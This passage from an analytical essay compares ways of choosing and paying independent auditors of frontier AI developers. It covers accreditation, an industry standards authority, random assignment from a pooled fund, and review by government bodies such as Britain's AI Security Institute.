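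On this scale, developers could go on paying their own auditors until level 3. But the obstacles to level 3 are mostly technical, such as the difficulty of tracking a company's computing power well enough to rule out secret training runs. Paying an auditor from a common fund requires no new technology, so developers could do it for a level 1 audit next year. The paper calls for progress by the end of 2026 on other ways of paying auditors, but doesn't recommend one because there is so little evidence on which works best.

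Some of the paper's many authors work at METR, Apollo or Transluce, three of the four assessors that OpenAI hired in November. All three would gain from more auditing, but the rule on payment would take away their most direct source of income from developers.

### Choice from an accredited list

Raji and colleagues' survey includes ten third-party audit schemes. In six, covering areas such as children's products, medical devices and company accounts, the company under review chooses and pays a private auditor. All six require the auditor to be accredited, so accreditation is the usual remedy when companies choose their own auditors.

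Accreditation excludes incompetent firms but still lets a developer look for the most lenient qualified one. Suppose ten accredited auditors miss 5%, 10%, 15% and so on up to 50% of serious flaws. An auditor chosen at random would miss 27.5% on average. A developer that knew their reputations and wanted an easy review would pick the one that misses 50%. If the accrediting body removed the three worst auditors, the developer could still pick one that misses 35%, which is worse than the average for a random choice from all ten.

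A body that keeps a list of approved auditors could do more than test them before listing them. US law requires a public body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, to inspect the auditors of listed companies. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which auditors whose work the board could inspect did better audits than auditors whose work it could not, most of whom were abroad. A similar body for AI could repeat some audits, punish careless audit firms and forbid auditors to sell other services to their clients. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, so the body would have to revise its standards often.

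Three US states moved towards this arrangement in 2026, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, from an advocacy group that helped with some of the bills:

- **Illinois** requires frontier developers to have an independent third-party audit every year, and sets rules on auditors' access and on publishing the results.
- **California** is creating a state register of AI auditors and will forbid anyone who isn't on it to offer an AI audit. A separate law asks a state agency to bring together working groups that will set standards for auditors.
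- **Virginia** asked a commission to study how the state could license auditors. Legislators may consider a bill in early 2027.

SB 53, a 2025 California law, already requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices because they have most of the expertise, but makes them disclose evidence that public bodies can check. The report concludes that California needs a stronger "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". Verification is therefore still the weaker part of the law, since disclosure helps only if someone able and willing to disagree with the company reads it.

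The Carnegie report's list of contributors shows how hard it is to find qualified reviewers without ties to a developer. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Neither move suggests that the report favours the companies. A register that excluded everyone with recent ties to a developer would lose many of the best-qualified candidates. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting former employees work on narrow technical questions but not lead an audit.

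### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that the three companies hoped to launch their own standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. The body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would certify outside auditors and set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The companies hadn't settled its enforcement powers.

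The companies were still considering whether the authority should assess models itself, according to ETV Bharat (2026). They had approached two former White House officials about running it: Sriram Krishnan, who advised on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed science policy. Either would bring experience from outside the industry, but would owe the job to the companies.

The plan copies FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. FINRA, however, answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency that must approve its rules. The AI companies had wanted federal oversight too, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. If the companies fund the authority and choose its leaders, auditors will still depend on the developers indirectly, because they will need the authority to keep certifying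 them.

OpenAI has little reason to want a lenient audit of Google, and Google has little reason to want one of OpenAI, so three rivals may choose a stricter auditor for one another than any of them would choose for itself. They could also share the cost of developing tests. But all three would benefit from standards they can meet without delaying a launch, and they might agree on rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

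Brundage and colleagues propose a design that would reduce both dangers. Several governments could appoint and remove members of the oversight body's board, and many of those members would come from outside the AI industry and the auditing business. The body would have several sources of funding, and a government would have final approval of its standards. The three companies could adopt most of this design voluntarily, but they would need at least one government's cooperation.

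### Assignment with pooled funding

In the Gujarat experiment, auditors reported much more honestly under rules that included random assignment and payment from a central fund. Raji and colleagues recommend that a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or that a central fund pay. Yet none of the ten third-party schemes in their survey assigns private auditors this way. In the four schemes where a regulator chooses and pays, the inspectors are public employees. An AI scheme would therefore have few working examples to copy.

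It could work as follows:

1. Every frontier developer pays into a fund according to its revenue.
2. An independent body keeps a pool of qualified teams and records their conflicts of interest.
3. The body draws a team by lot for each developer, leaving out any with a conflict. The team serves for a fixed term, say three years.
4. The fund pays a set fee, whatever the team finds.
5. The team sends its full report to the developer's board and to the body, which publishes a summary.
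6. Only the body can replace a team, for reasons such as missing flaws that the body has planted in test files.

Raising the money is the easy part. A 0.05% levy on a developer's annual revenue of $20 billion would raise $10 million, enough for about ten level 2 audits. The money could also come from insurers, who lose money if an audit misses a danger they have covered, or from business customers in fields such as health care.

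Expertise is scarcer. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people evaluate frontier AI full time for specialised nonprofits and government institutes. If six developers each released models at OpenAI's past pace of 3.4 a year, they would need about 20 audits a year. If each audit took ten people three months, this would require about 50 full-time auditors. A few hundred people could manage this, though they would have less time for research. The shortage would be worse in narrow fields, since very few people can judge both a language model and a laboratory procedure for making a virus. A simple lottery might send them to a company whose main risk is cyberattacks. The body could avoid this by drawing a separate expert for each kind of risk.

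Fixed terms have a different drawback. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supply-chain audits, cited by Raji and colleagues, found that auditors were more lenient with sites they had inspected before. But auditors need time to learn how a company works, and the evidence that compulsory rotation improves financial audits is mixed. Assigning a team for several years would at least avoid delaying each launch for a new draw and security check.

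The developers' best objection to this arrangement may be secrecy, since they must open their systems to people they didn't choose, some of whom will later work at a rival company. They should be able to challenge a team with a documented conflict of interest or poor security. But a right to reject teams without giving a reason would be dangerous, because developers could use it to exclude strict reviewers. Scientists who asked journals not to use certain reviewers seem to have known very well who would be strict.

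### Review by a government agency

Britain's AI Security Institute is the best-resourced public tester. Mint puts its annual budget at about £66 million, compared with $10 million for its American counterpart, and its technical staff at more than 100, which is more people than METR and Apollo have together. Developers don't pay these staff, many of whom took a pay cut to join. According to Brundage and colleagues, the British and American agencies have also found safety problems that developers fixed before release.

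But the institute sees new models only because developers let it. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British members of parliament on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, stresses that the institute isn't a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that it will get access before release or that anyone will act when its assessment differs from the company's. The committee lists the lack of independent verification of safety claims as one of ten gaps in Britain's safeguards.

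The committee wants a new regulator, separate from the institute, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The regulator would have legal power to require independent verification, to pause risky training and to delay or forbid a release. Ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, and the institute would supply the technical evidence. Because the regulator would issue the orders, the institute's researchers could keep a cooperative relationship with developers' engineers. But the power to require verification is much less useful if the developer can still pick the verifier, so the regulator would also need a say in that choice.

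The British government has so far emphasised cooperation. In November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered AI companies the institute's help with independent evaluation and called for an international agreement to let independent experts check developers (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*).

Government reviewers are appointed by governments rather than developers, but a foreign government's decision can still limit their access to models. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* includes reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from Britain's testing institute until an American review was complete. The institute said in September that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. It has since received other recent models, including a version of Gemini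 4.

Political priorities can also change quickly. President Trump dismissed fears about AI's risks as a hoax in September, according to Mint, and signed the accord with AI companies later that month. A tester whose agency depends on such a president might feel pressure to approve a model that helps American companies compete, or to delay one from a company that has fallen out of favour. Fixed terms for the agency's head and a duty to publish findings would help. Secrecy rules currently work against publication, since the British institute's staff sign strict non-disclosure agreements.

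Amodei has proposed regulating frontier AI as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft, with compulsory technical testing, so developers could not refuse a review. But an AI agency with too few staff could come to rely on developers' employees, as the FAA relies on Boeing's. Its reviews would then legally count as government reviews but be closer to those in the first column of the table.

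Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision, partly because they don't want any single institution to control AI oversight and partly because governments struggle to hire and keep experts in such a fast-moving field. The hiring problem is a weaker reason in Britain than in the United States, given the institute's size. The concern about a single institution having control applies everywhere, and it matters more if the reviewer can stop a launch.

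### Evaluators' own opinions

Officials have sometimes suspected outside evaluators of ideological ties, and even people who share the evaluators' views should answer that suspicion. Assessment organisations get money from philanthropy as well as from developers, and donors who worry about AI catastrophes are more likely than others to fund tests for catastrophic risks. Someone who has spent years studying how AI might escape human control probably thinks such an escape is more likely than the average engineer does. Agreement with a cause can affect a reviewer's verdict, as can dependence on a company.

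None of the four arrangements removes this kind of bias if all the available evaluators share an outlook. Excluding everyone who worries about AI would not make the pool more neutral, because it would leave the people most likely to agree with the developers.

A varied pool of auditors would help, as would a rule that auditors publish their tests and pass marks before seeing the results. The body that assigns auditors could also test each team on a mix of files that are sound and files with planted flaws. Developers and officials could then argue about an auditor's record instead of guessing at their beliefs.
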